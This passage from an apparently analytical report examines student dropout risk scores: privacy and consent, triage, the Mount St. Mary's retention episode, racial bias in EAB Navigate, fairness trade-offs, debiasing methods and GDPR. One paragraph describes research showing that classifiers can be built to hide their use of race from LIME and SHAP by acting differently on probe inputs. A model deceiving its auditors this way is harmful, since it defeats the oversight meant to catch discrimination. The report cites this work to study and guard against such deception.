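The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson offers a narrower version of the objection that this reply does not answer. On his account, treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to how they have actually run their own lives, which does not require ignoring statistics. Failed courses and missed deadlines are things Lena did, whereas her home district and her parents' schooling are not. A university therefore has a moral reason to prefer inputs about conduct, even where background would predict slightly better. Conduct can be hard to distinguish from circumstance, because a week without a login may reflect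 a choice or a hospital stay. Slade and Prinsloo also ask whether it is ethical to ignore background when research shows that it predicts who will struggle, since those students might lose help they need.

How the university uses the score matters as much as how the model reached it. The model from earlier in this report raised 130 false alarms. A friendly phone call would take ten minutes of each of those students' time, but refusing them enrolment would wrong 130 people because of what other students did.

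### Privacy, consent and being watched

Rubel and Jones treat privacy as a relation between a person, some information about her, and somebody who may or may not have access to it. Lena's grades are not private from her advisor, but they are private from an employer. Similarly, it may be reasonable for the university to study how often students watch recorded lectures, and still unreasonable to show Lena's viewing habits to the lecturer who marks her work. So although universities have always kept grades, a dashboard that shows scattered records to new viewers needs a separate justification for each of them.

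They connect privacy to autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life, in three ways. People may simply value doing some things unobserved. People under observation may start to act on the watcher's values instead of their own. And people need information to understand their own situation, even where it would not change what they do. The last point is an argument against secret scores. If Lena's advisor can see Lena's score of 55% and Lena doesn't know such scores exist, Lena misunderstands what their meeting is about.

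Some evidence supports the second. Slade and Prinsloo cite a 2006 study in which students who knew the institution was watching changed their writing style and the topics they discussed online. Reacting to being watched also harms the model's predictions, because students who know that clicks count can click more without learning more.

Slade and Prinsloo propose treating students as agents who help to interpret their own data. They see few reasons not to tell students how the university uses the data and which models it applies, and they want the university to obtain informed consent and renew it as its uses of the data change. Students who understand the consequences could opt out of personalized support, but not out of the anonymous statistics that universities must report to funders. Jones, in *Learning analytics and higher education*, also proposes consent mechanisms to protect students'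 privacy and autonomy.

Universities that ask for consent usually do so at registration, when, as Slade and Tait observe, many students have never heard of learning analytics. They suggest that universities could ask again when they want to use the data to intervene. Even then, a student who needs the degree is badly placed to refuse. Sclater (2014), in *Code of practice for learning analytics*, a review for the British education-technology body Jisc, borrows a principle from psychologists' ethics here: the greater the difference in power, the heavier the professional's responsibility. (Whether consent is the right legal basis is a different question.)

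Slade and Prinsloo cite studies in which students seemed to find the logging of their activity quite acceptable, but doubt that students know how much of it goes on. Jones later took part in a project on this subject at eight American institutions, which he discussed in a 2019 interview with Project Information Literacy. In more than 100 interviews, the researchers found that undergraduates mostly did not know about these practices. The students saw possible benefits, but cared who would receive the data and thought consent was valuable and necessary. Interviews of this kind can't show how common a view is, but they suggest that students may raise no objection because nobody has told them about the practices.

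The best reply to the privacy objection is that help requires some monitoring, and that the students who opt out may be the ones who need help most. This reply is convincing for grades, but less so for login times and building access, unless the university has checked that these data identify students it would miss by looking only at failed courses.

### Who gets the call?

A university that has a list of students who will probably fail is making a decision if it ignores the list. Slade and Tait ask whether a university that has calculated a student's chance of finishing a module is obliged to act on it, and note that many institutions can't reach everyone they identify. Sclater reports a Kantian argument that a university has a duty to act if its predictions demonstrably lead to something useful it can do.

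With too few staff, meeting the duty means rationing help. Prinsloo and Slade (2014), in *Educational Triage in Open Distance Learning*, compare this with triage, which armies developed in the First World War to sort the wounded. Doctors first treat the people whom immediate care can save, let others wait, and may withhold treatment from those whom the available resources cannot save. Triage in education would divide students into those who will pass anyway, those who could pass with help, and those who will fail regardless.

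English league tables ranked secondary schools by the share of pupils who earned enough grades of C or above, which gave schools a reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D. Prinsloo and Slade cite a 2005 study of all state secondary pupils in England, which found that low-ability pupils did worse in schools where more of their classmates were on that border.

A risk score is a poor basis for triage because it measures who is likely to fail, and triage depends on who would benefit from help. Suppose an advisor has time for 100 calls:

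| Students she could call | Risk of leaving | Extra students who stay because of the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at high risk | 90% | 2 |
| 100 like Lena | 55% | 10 |

She should call students like Lena if she wants to keep as many students as possible, or the others if she thinks the worst-off should get help first. The dashboard shows her the middle column. I invented the last column, which most universities could fill in only by running a trial.

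The medical comparison also fails because a university that gave up on students at 90% risk would be using a much looser standard than a hospital does. Prinsloo and Slade report that doctors often call treatment futile when the chance of survival is below 1%, whereas one in ten students at 90% risk will stay without any help.

Prinsloo and Slade adapt four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, acting in the student's interest, doing no harm, and justice. Under the principle of autonomy, a student might refuse compulsory support, provided she knows the consequences. Justice in medicine means that doctors should ignore race and social status when they decide whom to treat, but Prinsloo and Slade think universities should consider these factors where past injustice still affects who succeeds, as in South Africa.

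These are arguments against making predictions without the staff to respond, or without a rule for which students to help first, not against prediction itself. A university could set that rule, and tell students what it is, before it starts using the model.

### Mount St. Mary's: early warning as a way out

In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University, a Catholic university in Maryland, wanted to find struggling first-year students early so that some of them would leave. The university's retention rate would count only students still enrolled on 25 September, according to *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, a report on leaked emails in the student newspaper, The Mountain Echo. "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th," wrote Newman, who expected this to raise retention by 4% to 5%.

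His staff were about to give new students a survey at orientation. Its introduction presented it as a way for them to discover more about themselves, with no wrong answers. Jaschik (2016) reported in *The Questions Developed to Cull Students* that the survey asked whether they had felt depressed in the past week, whether they had a learning disability and whether they were confident that their family could pay. It also asked for their student ID numbers.

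Several colleagues resisted. The associate provost wrote that the university could not dismiss students "because we think they won't succeed". Greg Murry, who ran the first-year programme, told Newman that he might be removing students who would succeed. According to Murry, Newman answered that "there will be some collateral damage" and that professors should stop thinking of students as "cuddly bunnies" and drown them. Newman's office extended the deadline to 2 October, but the faculty handed over no names.

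About 78% of the university's first-year students returned for a second year, according to Inside Higher Ed. In an invented class of 450, that would be 351 students. If, before the count, the university pushes out 25 students who would not have returned, the rate rises to 351 out of 425, or 83%, although no more students have stayed. But if the forecast is about as good as the model that was wrong about half its flags, 13 of the 25 would have returned. The rate is then 338 out of 425, or 80%, so the university would have gained less than two points by pushing out 13 students who would have come back.

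John Coyne gave a different account in Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*. He wrote that the programme was meant to find and help at-risk students in their first six weeks, and that staff would discuss leaving, with a tuition refund, only if necessary. Newman told *The Washington Post* that some students might be better off at a cheaper public institution. That is a reasonable view of a particular student, since it is better to leave in week five with a refund than in May with a debt. But Newman set his target of 20 to 25 the evening before any student had filled in the survey, so it can't have been based on their answers.

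Newman then asked the provost, who had questioned the plan, to resign, and the university fired two faculty members, one of them tenured. Newman resigned on 29 February 2016 (Scott, 2016, *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*).

The plan involved no dashboard, and it failed because the people who knew the students would not give Newman the names he needed. A risk score would have provided those names. Slade and Tait accept that leaving is sometimes best for a student, but see an ethical problem when conversations about leaving mainly protect the institution's success rate. A university could test itself by asking whether it would give the same advice the day after the count.

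### The wrong of not looking

If a university holds Lena's records, accepts her fees for another year and never checks how she is doing, it avoids every objection so far, but she may still have a complaint. She knows that she failed two courses, but only the university knows how students with two failures usually fare and what those who recovered did next.

Despite their worries, Slade and Prinsloo make it one of their six principles that higher education must use data. Prinsloo and Slade write that access to higher education "should never be providing access to failure". Declining to predict also leaves informal judgement in place. A student whose parents went to university, or whose professor likes her, may get an early warning in conversation, while the others find out when the marks come out.

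The case for looking for students who may fail depends on whether the university can help them. Extra advising at eleven American universities produced no average gain in graduation rates, so the duty to look is weaker than vendors imply. Had it raised those rates by ten points, choosing not to look would be very hard to defend. Some duty remains, because a university can see a failed course or an unpaid bill without any model and can often do something about either. That supports looking at the records it already needs for teaching, but it doesn't justify asking new students about depression and storing the answers under their student numbers.

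On balance, predicting failure seems defensible in itself. The serious objections concern who sees the prediction, what data go into it and what the university does next.

### What an explanation can answer

Explanations help most when a student feels judged by other students' records. If Lena can see which of her records raised her score, she can point out a mistake in her transcript or mention a week she spent in hospital. She also gets the understanding of her own situation that Rubel and Jones think respect for autonomy requires.

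Explaining a risk score could reduce or increase the harm of labelling a student. "Two failed courses" is a less crushing message than "red", because it describes courses rather than the student. But a list of reasons may also make a wrong forecast more convincing, and a student who believes the forecast has more reason to give up. No study discussed here has tested which effect is larger. Many students may not read the reasons at all. In the second Ecuadorian study, participants did not open the explanation in 49% of the planning tasks, and they spent an average of 14 seconds on it.

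An explanation that lists "weeks without a login" at least lets Lena know that somebody is counting her logins, but it gives her no chance to object. It also doesn't explain triage. Her chart shows why she scored 55%, but to find out why the advisor phoned someone else, she needs the university's rule for allocating calls.

Better explanations might have made matters worse at Mount St. Mary's. Newman could not get professors to name students on thin evidence. They would have been easier to persuade with twenty-five accurate charts, each listing good reasons to expect a student to leave.

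## Are the risk scores fair to different groups of students?

Navigate, EAB's advising software, rates each student's risk of dropping out of their current major as high, moderate or low. In March 2021, the news outlet The Markup reported how these ratings differed by race at four large public universities: Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M. According to *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), a newsletter by the outlet's editor, Julia Angwin, the software labelled Black students high-risk at about two to four times the rate of white students.

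The reporter Todd Feathers obtained the figures under public-records laws. He asked the Massachusetts campus for its students' predicted scores by race, gender, major and grade average (Feathers, 2020, *UMass EAB data request*). He reported that EAB trains a separate model for each client, using two to ten or more years of data on that university's own students. Nearly all the universities in the investigation used race as an input, and for several it was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables that most influenced the score.

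The Markup's follow-up article, *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*, reports that universities rarely told advisors how EAB calculated the scores or trained them to interpret the results. At several universities, including Texas A&M, even administrators did not know that race was an input. Advisors saw a student's rating first, and a function called Major Explorer then showed them how the student's risk might fall in a different major. Experts told The Markup that this would probably push Black students out of science, mathematics and engineering.

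Major Explorer may tempt high-risk students most to change subject. Suppose it works like Lena's formula, and changing from physics to another subject lowers the log-odds of leaving by 0.8. A student's risk would drop from 20% to 10%, but a student at 60% would drop to 40%, and the score would perhaps change colour. As with Lena's fees, changing subject may not actually lower the student's risk by the amount shown.

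EAB replied that universities decide which variables to use. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action". It was unlikely to do so where administrators did not know race was in the model. Texas A&M announced that it would remove the scores from advisors' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race, while Houston made no changes. At Massachusetts Amherst, some staff lost access to the scores, but at least one professor could still see them.

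The fourfold gap is only a difference in how often the software flagged students, so testing for bias requires knowing which students left. If Black students at these universities were also leaving more often, because of money or how the university treated them, a model could produce a large gap while estimating everyone's risk correctly.

### Three measures that cannot all hold

Suppose Y is 1 if a student leaves and 0 if she succeeds, S is her risk score, c is the cutoff, and A and B are two groups of students. Researchers mostly use three measures of fairness:

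- **Calibration within groups.** A score means the same risk in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s.
- **Equal false-alarm rates.** Among students who succeed, the model flags the same share of each group: P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, A) = P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, B).
- **Equal missed-student rates.** Among students who leave, the model overlooks the same share of each group: P(S < c | Y = 1, A) = P(S < c | Y = 1, B).

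All three seem like minimum requirements. Suppose there are two groups of 500 students, every student has a risk score of either 20% or 60%, and the scores are exactly right in both groups. The university flags the students who score 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 60% (flagged) | 100, of whom 60 leave | 300, of whom 180 leave |
| Score 20% (not flagged) | 400, of whom 80 leave | 200, of whom 40 leave |
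| False-alarm rate | 40 of 360 = 11% | 120 of 280 = 43% |
| Missed-student rate | 80 of 140 = 57% | 40 of 220 = 18% |

Successful students in group B are about four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in group A, and students who leave group A are about three times as likely to be missed as those who leave group B. The model flags 60% of group B and 20% of group A, a threefold gap like those at the four universities, although group B's students are only about 1.6 times as likely to leave (44% against 28%). So correct scores can produce a gap of that size, but this does not show that EAB's scores were correct.

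The university could try to make the false-alarm rates equal. To raise group A's rate to 43%, it would have to flag about 143 of the group A students who score 20%, but no group B students with the same score. The missed-student rates would still differ, at 37% for group A and 18% for group B. To lower group B's false-alarm rate to 11% instead, it would have to stop flagging about 222 of the 300 group B students who score 60%, and it would then miss 79% of the group B students who leave.

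Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

The false-alarm rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m), where p is the share of the group who leave, v is the share of flags that are right, and m is the missed-student rate. For group A this gives 0.28/0.72 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.43 = 0.11, and for group B it gives 0.44/0.56 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.82 = 0.43. If flags are right equally often in both groups but the groups leave at different rates, the false-alarm and missed-student rates cannot both match.

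Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three fairness conditions, none of which depends on a cutoff, can all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups leave at the same rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for successful students in both groups, and the same average score for leavers in both groups. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal leaving rates. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including advisors estimating the risks themselves.

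The argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was of this kind. Angwin's team at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings and showed that they occur together when the groups reoffend at different rates, here 51% and 39%.

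The theorem doesn't justify every gap, because a real model can have larger gaps than the theorem requires, or it can be badly calibrated for one group.

### Who gets which error

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, measured error rates in a nationally representative American survey that followed people who were in 10th grade in 2002. For those who attended a four-year institution, they predicted whether each would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. They used 27 common inputs, such as grades, test scores and family background, and trained a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine (a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes). All were about 77% accurate on students held out of training. The random forest made these errors:

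| | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail (false alarms) | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed (missed students) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

A later summary, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), gives 20% for Black graduates. Its figures for missed students differ by a few points, but the pattern is the same.

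Gándara and colleagues treat a prediction of success as the favourable result, so they read both columns as bias against Black and Hispanic students. But the table also resembles the invented example, because Black students in the survey graduated less often than white students (56% against 72%) and got more false alarms and fewer misses. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that predictions of failure were right about 74% of the time for Black students and 53% for white students. Overall accuracy was between 73% and 76% for all four groups, so the model seems to have made different kinds of mistakes about Black and Hispanic students, not many more mistakes.

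Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which students the models disadvantage. They used records from Virginia's community colleges to build two logistic regressions, one predicting whether a student would pass a course with a C or better and the other whether a student would earn a credential within six years. Neither model used race. Among the 30% of students with the lowest predicted chance of passing a course, 53.8% of white students passed, compared with 47.2% of Black students. The gap appeared at nearly every score, so the course model was too optimistic about Black students.

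A college with a limited number of tutoring places would therefore give some of them to white students at lower risk than Black students it had turned away. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the least risky flagged white student with the riskiest unflagged Black student, and repeated this until both flagged groups passed at the same rate. When the riskiest tenth of students were flagged, the corrected list had 23% more Black students and 14% fewer white students. These figures probably overstate the bias, because the method compares the average pass rates of flagged students, and a group with more students at the very highest risk would have a lower average even if every score were correct.

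The same model looks too harsh on Black students when judged by the usual error rates. It flagged about 60% of the Black students who would not pass, compared with 52% of the white students, and it wrongly flagged a larger share of successful Black students than of successful white students. Both findings can be true because the model's inputs captured only part of the difference in pass rates (69% for Black students, 80% for white students), so it flagged Black students more often than white students, but less often than their results warranted.

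Bird and colleagues then looked for the cause of the bias. Shrinking the non-Black sample to the size of the Black one did not help much, so a lack of Black students in the data was not the main problem. Using separate models for the most popular courses and programmes did not help much either. The bias was more than twice as large for first-term students, who have no college record yet, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. The models were also slightly less accurate for Black students in general. Colleges that score students on arrival, when help might do the most good, may therefore be using the scores when they are least fair.

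The size of the bias also depends on the cutoff for flagging students. In the published version of *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) found that bias in the credential model was over five times as large when the riskiest tenth of students were flagged as when the riskier half were. In the course model, bias was larger when the riskier half were flagged. An audit at one cutoff can therefore miss a problem at another.

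### When a false alarm costs a phone call, and when it costs a degree

Gándara and colleagues point out that the effects of these errors depend on how a university uses the predictions. In admissions, a Black applicant who would have graduated may lose a place because the model wrongly predicted failure. In advising, she may end up in an easier major than she could have managed. In a support programme, she gets a call she didn't need, while a white student who is about to leave gets none.

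Chouldechova makes a similar distinction in criminal justice, between tools that lead to a stricter penalty and tools that decide who gets help. So which group is worse off in the invented example depends on what happens to flagged students. If they get tutoring, group A is worse off, because the university fails to flag 57% of the group's leavers. If they get a suggestion to drop physics, group B is worse off, because 43% of its successful students would get that suggestion.

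Navigate uses the same rating for outreach and for advice about majors. A generous cutoff suits the phone calls but does damage in Major Explorer, and no single cutoff works for both. A university could keep the scores for outreach and remove them from conversations about majors. This would be a narrower change than Texas A&M made, and it would address the worst of the harm that The Markup's experts feared.

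Where a university lets software recommend subjects, *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) proposes testing whether the recommendations differ by protected group after controlling for legitimate factors. Someone must decide which factors count as legitimate. For example, controlling for admission test scores could make much of a racial gap disappear from the audit even though the recommendations stayed the same.

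The benefit of extra flags is also easy to exaggerate. Most of the trials described earlier found that additional advising or calls did not raise completion. Georgia State did see a gain, however, and it came almost entirely from Black students.

### Does leaving out race help?

Removing race from the model, as Texas A&M requested, is the most common remedy. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested this approach in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, using data on 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. They built each model with and without gender, minority status, first-generation status and financial need, training on earlier cohorts and testing on the 2018 entrants.

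The results hardly changed. For campus students, both versions were 83.9% accurate and identified 54.1% of those who did not return the following year. (About 83% returned, so predicting that everyone would return would have been nearly as accurate.) The gaps between groups were also about the same in both.

The researchers examined two possible reasons why the model predicted dropout almost as well without the four attributes. First, the attributes were very weak predictors at this university, even in combination. Second, the other inputs might have carried the same information. To test this, the researchers tried to predict each attribute from the remaining inputs, and could predict only gender to any real degree.

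Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend including the attributes, because doing so moved disadvantaged students down the risk list. The effect was tiny, with first-generation students on campus falling by an average of 62 places out of 14,275 and other students rising by 27. Whether this makes the list fairer depends, again, on how the list is used, since a lower place means less stigma but also a later phone call.

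In Virginia, one team built two models from the same records, and including race affected them differently. In the model that predicted whether students would pass a course, it reduced calibration bias without reducing accuracy. In the model that predicted whether they would earn a credential, it slightly increased the bias, and using separate models for Black and white students increased it much more for the highest-risk students. With the other inputs in the model, being Black had a weight of −0.3 on the log-odds of passing a course, but close to zero (−0.03) on the log-odds of earning a credential.

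Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that removing race doesn't necessarily help, because an algorithm can infer it from combinations of postcode, high school and family income. Inputs that indirectly carry information about a protected attribute are called proxies. The Virginia models used no postcodes, but nine of the ten strongest predictors in the course model differed between Black and white students. Black students' grade averages, for instance, were 15% to 20% lower. A university that deletes the race column will therefore probably still see a racial gap in its flags, and the scores may become less accurate for Black students. To find out, it would need to compare the models with and without race on its own records.

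### Correcting the model, or only its output

Developers can also try to correct the bias. Gándara and colleagues tested four techniques:

- Reweighting gives successful students from disadvantaged groups more influence in training. It barely helped.
- The disparate impact remover alters inputs such as native language until they no longer reveal a student's group. It narrowed the gaps, most of all for Black students.
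- Exponentiated gradient reduction builds a fairness requirement into the training itself. It worked best overall.
- The meta fair classifier also works during training. It evened out the error rates but not the overall share of each group predicted to succeed.

The last technique raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is odd because four ordinary models all peaked at about 77% on the same data. Someone should check that result before anyone relies on it.

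The paper calls common techniques "generally ineffective at eliminating disparities" because none removed the gaps for every group on every measure, which the theorem rules out in any case. Gándara and Anahideh later reported that techniques applied during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. This is compatible with the paper's conclusion because it concerns one error in one group. The 2% is well below the 12% for white graduates before correction, so the correction may have reversed a gap. A model can also nearly eliminate such errors in a group by predicting success for almost everyone in it, which leaves more of its struggling students without help.

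Anahideh, a co-author of both works, told Education Week (2024), "There isn’t one unique solution to address the bias." Adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds was not enough, partly because admission test scores are closely tied to race, and low scores predict graduation less reliably for Black and Hispanic students.

A university that buys its model usually can't retrain it, so it can only adjust the model's scores or flags. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of doing this. They trained a model on half of 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, Canada, kept the rest for calibration and testing, and then treated the model as if a vendor had locked it. The model scored students at enrolment.

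One method nearly equalized the false-alarm rates of women and men, which had been 3.4% and 6.9%, by predicting success for many more students. A dashboard that tracked only the gap in false alarms would have shown an improvement, even though the model missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%.

Two methods made things worse for a different reason. The researchers had set both methods to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were fewer than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, against 76% of domestic students. Both methods raised the international figure further, and one increased the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56% to 77%. The researchers then set the methods to favour the group with the lowest predicted success. One method cut the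 gap from 16 points to about 9 but caused the model to miss more struggling domestic students, and the other had no effect.

Another method forced the share of students predicted to succeed to about 50% in every group, so it flagged about half of all students. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact. A method that fits a separate correction for each group changed only 23 of 42,138 predictions when it adjusted for age, and none when it adjusted for gender or residency.

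McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where a dashboard's figures for different groups converge but the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Their exact error rates come from one college and a stand-in model, not from any vendor's product. Their lesson about setting up a correction should still carry over, because a college that doesn't know why a gap exists can easily make it worse.

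No method reliably helped the smallest group, students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown. There were 154 of them in all, and 42 in the test data. About 18 of those 42 succeeded, so wrongly flagging one more of them would raise the group's false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points. A university can't show whether its scores are fair to a group that small.

### What an explanation reveals about race

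If race is an input, a faithful explanation will show it. Suppose Lena is Black, and her university adds a weight of 0.3 for Black students to its risk formula, about the same as in Virginia's course model. Her risk rises from 55% to 62%, and a SHAP chart lists race among the reasons. An advisor might find that hard to defend to Lena, which is a good reason for her to see it. A chart like this would also have shown Texas A&M's administrators what was in their model, which they instead learned from a journalist.

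Once the university removes race from the model, the chart explaining a student's risk score might list her test scores and high school instead. The chart would describe the model accurately and would seem unbiased. But it covers one student at a time, so it can't show that an input raises one group's risk scores far more than another's. A developer can check for this by averaging each input's contribution within each group, or by repeating Yu and colleagues' test of whether the other inputs predict race.

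Someone could also deliberately hide a model's use of race, because many of the altered student records that LIME and SHAP run through a model look unlike any real student's. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes classifiers that exploit this by judging real people only by race and artificial cases by something harmless. Standard versions of both methods then failed to list race as an important input for any of the people tested. This requires deliberate deception, and there is no evidence that a vendor of student-success software has tried it. Still, if LIME or SHAP doesn't list race as important, that doesn't prove a black-box model ignores it.

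Even an accurate chart of the reasons for a score does not show the kind of racial disparity Bird and colleagues found in Virginia. The reasons shown for Lena's score would be the same whether 45% or 65% of Black students with that score go on to leave. To find the actual rate, the university needs past scores and the students' outcomes and race, but not the vendor's model.

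## What does data-protection law in Europe and Britain require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, governs every step in making and using a risk score. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply it, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR restricts data on ethnicity more tightly than grades or logins. A European university would need a lawful reason to record its students' ethnicity before it could check its scores against outcomes for each ethnic group.

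Suppose Lena studies at a public university in an EU country. Her risk score is personal data because it is information about an identifiable person, even though a model produced it and it may be wrong. Producing the score is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The GDPR permits profiling, but the university must be able to show that it followed the rules, even if a vendor runs the software on its behalf.

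### A lawful basis for the score

Article 6 lists six grounds for processing personal data, and a university needs at least one of them. Three are realistic for a dashboard.

A public university will usually rely on the public-task ground, which covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest laid down by EU or national law. A law that requires universities to teach and examine may not mention predicting who will leave, so lawyers can disagree about whether it covers a model that counts logins. Norway's Expert Group for learning analytics, which advised the education ministry in 2023, found that universities there considered the legal basis ambiguous. It named this as one reason they made little use of learning analytics in teaching.

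The second ground is legitimate interests, which allows an organisation to process data for its own interests unless the rights of the people concerned override them. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so it suits a private university better than Lena's.

Consent is a weak legal basis for student risk scores, even though it looks like the most respectful choice. It must be freely given, specific and informed, and a student must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Under recital 43, part of the GDPR preamble that guides interpretation, consent should not be the basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if one is a public authority. The imbalance of power described earlier therefore weakens consent legally as well as ethically. A student who ticks a box at registration also knows little about a model the university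 will build two years later.

Andrew Cormack, then an adviser at Jisc, proposed a way round this in a 2016 paper, *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics*, by separating analysis from intervention. In the analysis, the university looks for patterns across many students' records and takes no action towards any individual. Its legal basis is legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh the risks to students and protect them from harm. In the intervention, the university matches a pattern to a particular student and offers her help. It asks for consent at that point, when she can see what she is agreeing to.

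Under this scheme, Lena's university could learn from past records that students with two failed courses and unpaid fees often leave. It would then ask Lena whether she wants an advisor to look at her situation. This gives her a more meaningful choice than ticking a box at registration, and the university can still use the data of students who would have ignored the box.

But the university has to score Lena to know that it should ask her, so the prediction comes before the consent. The students in most trouble may also be the ones who don't answer emails. Cormack was writing before the GDPR applied, so a public university would now have to rely on its public task instead of legitimate interests. His distinction still fits the law well. The GDPR treats statistics as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, provided there are safeguards, and under recital 162 nobody should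 use the results to take measures about a particular person.

### What may go into the model

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lena's university recorded her debt in order to collect fees, and its course system logged her visits in order to operate. Before reusing either record for a risk score, the university has to consider how close the new purpose is to the old one, what students would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the student and what safeguards exist.

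A university can easily justify using a failed course as a reason to offer tutoring, since it records grades partly to see how students are doing. Using door-card records to guess who is losing interest is much harder to defend. The purpose-limitation principle also restricts how the scores can be used afterwards. A university that scored students in order to help them could not simply give the scores to a president who wanted some of them to leave before the official enrolment count.

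Data minimisation means using only the data necessary for the purpose. The comparison suggested earlier, between the full model and a list based only on programme and failed courses, would give a university evidence of whether the extra data are necessary. Unless the full model identified clearly more of the students who later left, tracking logins would be hard to justify in law.

Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, including racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Processing them is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European university that copied Navigate's use of race as an input would need one of these exceptions.

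Data can be sensitive because of what a reader could deduce from them, which makes the boundary harder to find. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. If Lena's advisor types "in hospital" into the notes, that is health data, and so is an input showing that a student uses the disability service. A week without a login is not health data, because it could have many causes.

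A postcode is a more difficult case because it may be correlated with ethnicity across thousands of students without revealing the ethnicity of any one of them. Using it as an ordinary input probably falls outside Article 9, but using it to estimate each student's ethnicity probably falls within it, even if the aim is to audit the model for bias. This is awkward because removing race from a model often leaves the gaps between groups in place, and a university that holds no data on ethnicity can't detect them.

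### Objecting, and assessing the risk in advance

If the university relies on its public task or on legitimate interests, Lena can object to the profiling under Article 21. She has to give reasons that relate to her own situation. She might explain that she failed both courses while she was ill and doesn't want staff to see a forecast built on that term. The university must then stop the profiling unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It could stop scoring her and still keep her grades. If it relied on consent, she could withdraw it without giving a reason.

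The university must tell students about the right to object no later than its first communication with them, clearly and separately from other information. This matters because many students in the American interviews described earlier didn't know such systems existed.

The university must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before switching on the dashboard if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. An assessment is compulsory where an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and takes significant decisions on that basis. European regulators list nine signs of high risk and consider two usually enough to require an assessment. A typical dashboard shows at least three, because it scores people, combines datasets collected for different reasons, and covers a large number of people. A university should therefore assume that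 it needs an assessment.

The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For Lena's dashboard, a serious assessment would state how many flags are false alarms, who sees the score and what staff do with it. Proportionality also depends on the benefit, so the assessors should consider the trial at eleven American universities, where extra advising did not raise graduation rates on average. They should also ask students for their views where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the university must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

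### When is a score an automated decision?

Article 22, the strictest rule, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) splits this into three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, no human plays a meaningful part in it, and its effects are serious.

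Most uses of a dashboard fail the condition on effects. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities gave access to education, such as university admissions, as an example of a significant matter. The scale might run like this for Lena:

| What the university does with her score | Is the effect on Lena significant? |
|---|---|
| Emails her about tutoring | Probably not |
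| Gives the last tutoring places to students with higher scores | Arguable |
| Limits how many courses she may take | Probably |
| Refuses to let her enrol again | Yes |

Signing off on a decision at the end of the process doesn't count as human involvement. The authorities wrote that the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

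A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the university relies on a contract or consent, Lena can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. If the model uses special categories of data, the decision is lawful only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

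### SCHUFA and two advisors

Since the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a company that only calculates scores can no longer argue that it decides nothing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA declined to tell the applicant how it had weighted the data, arguing that the bank had made the decision.

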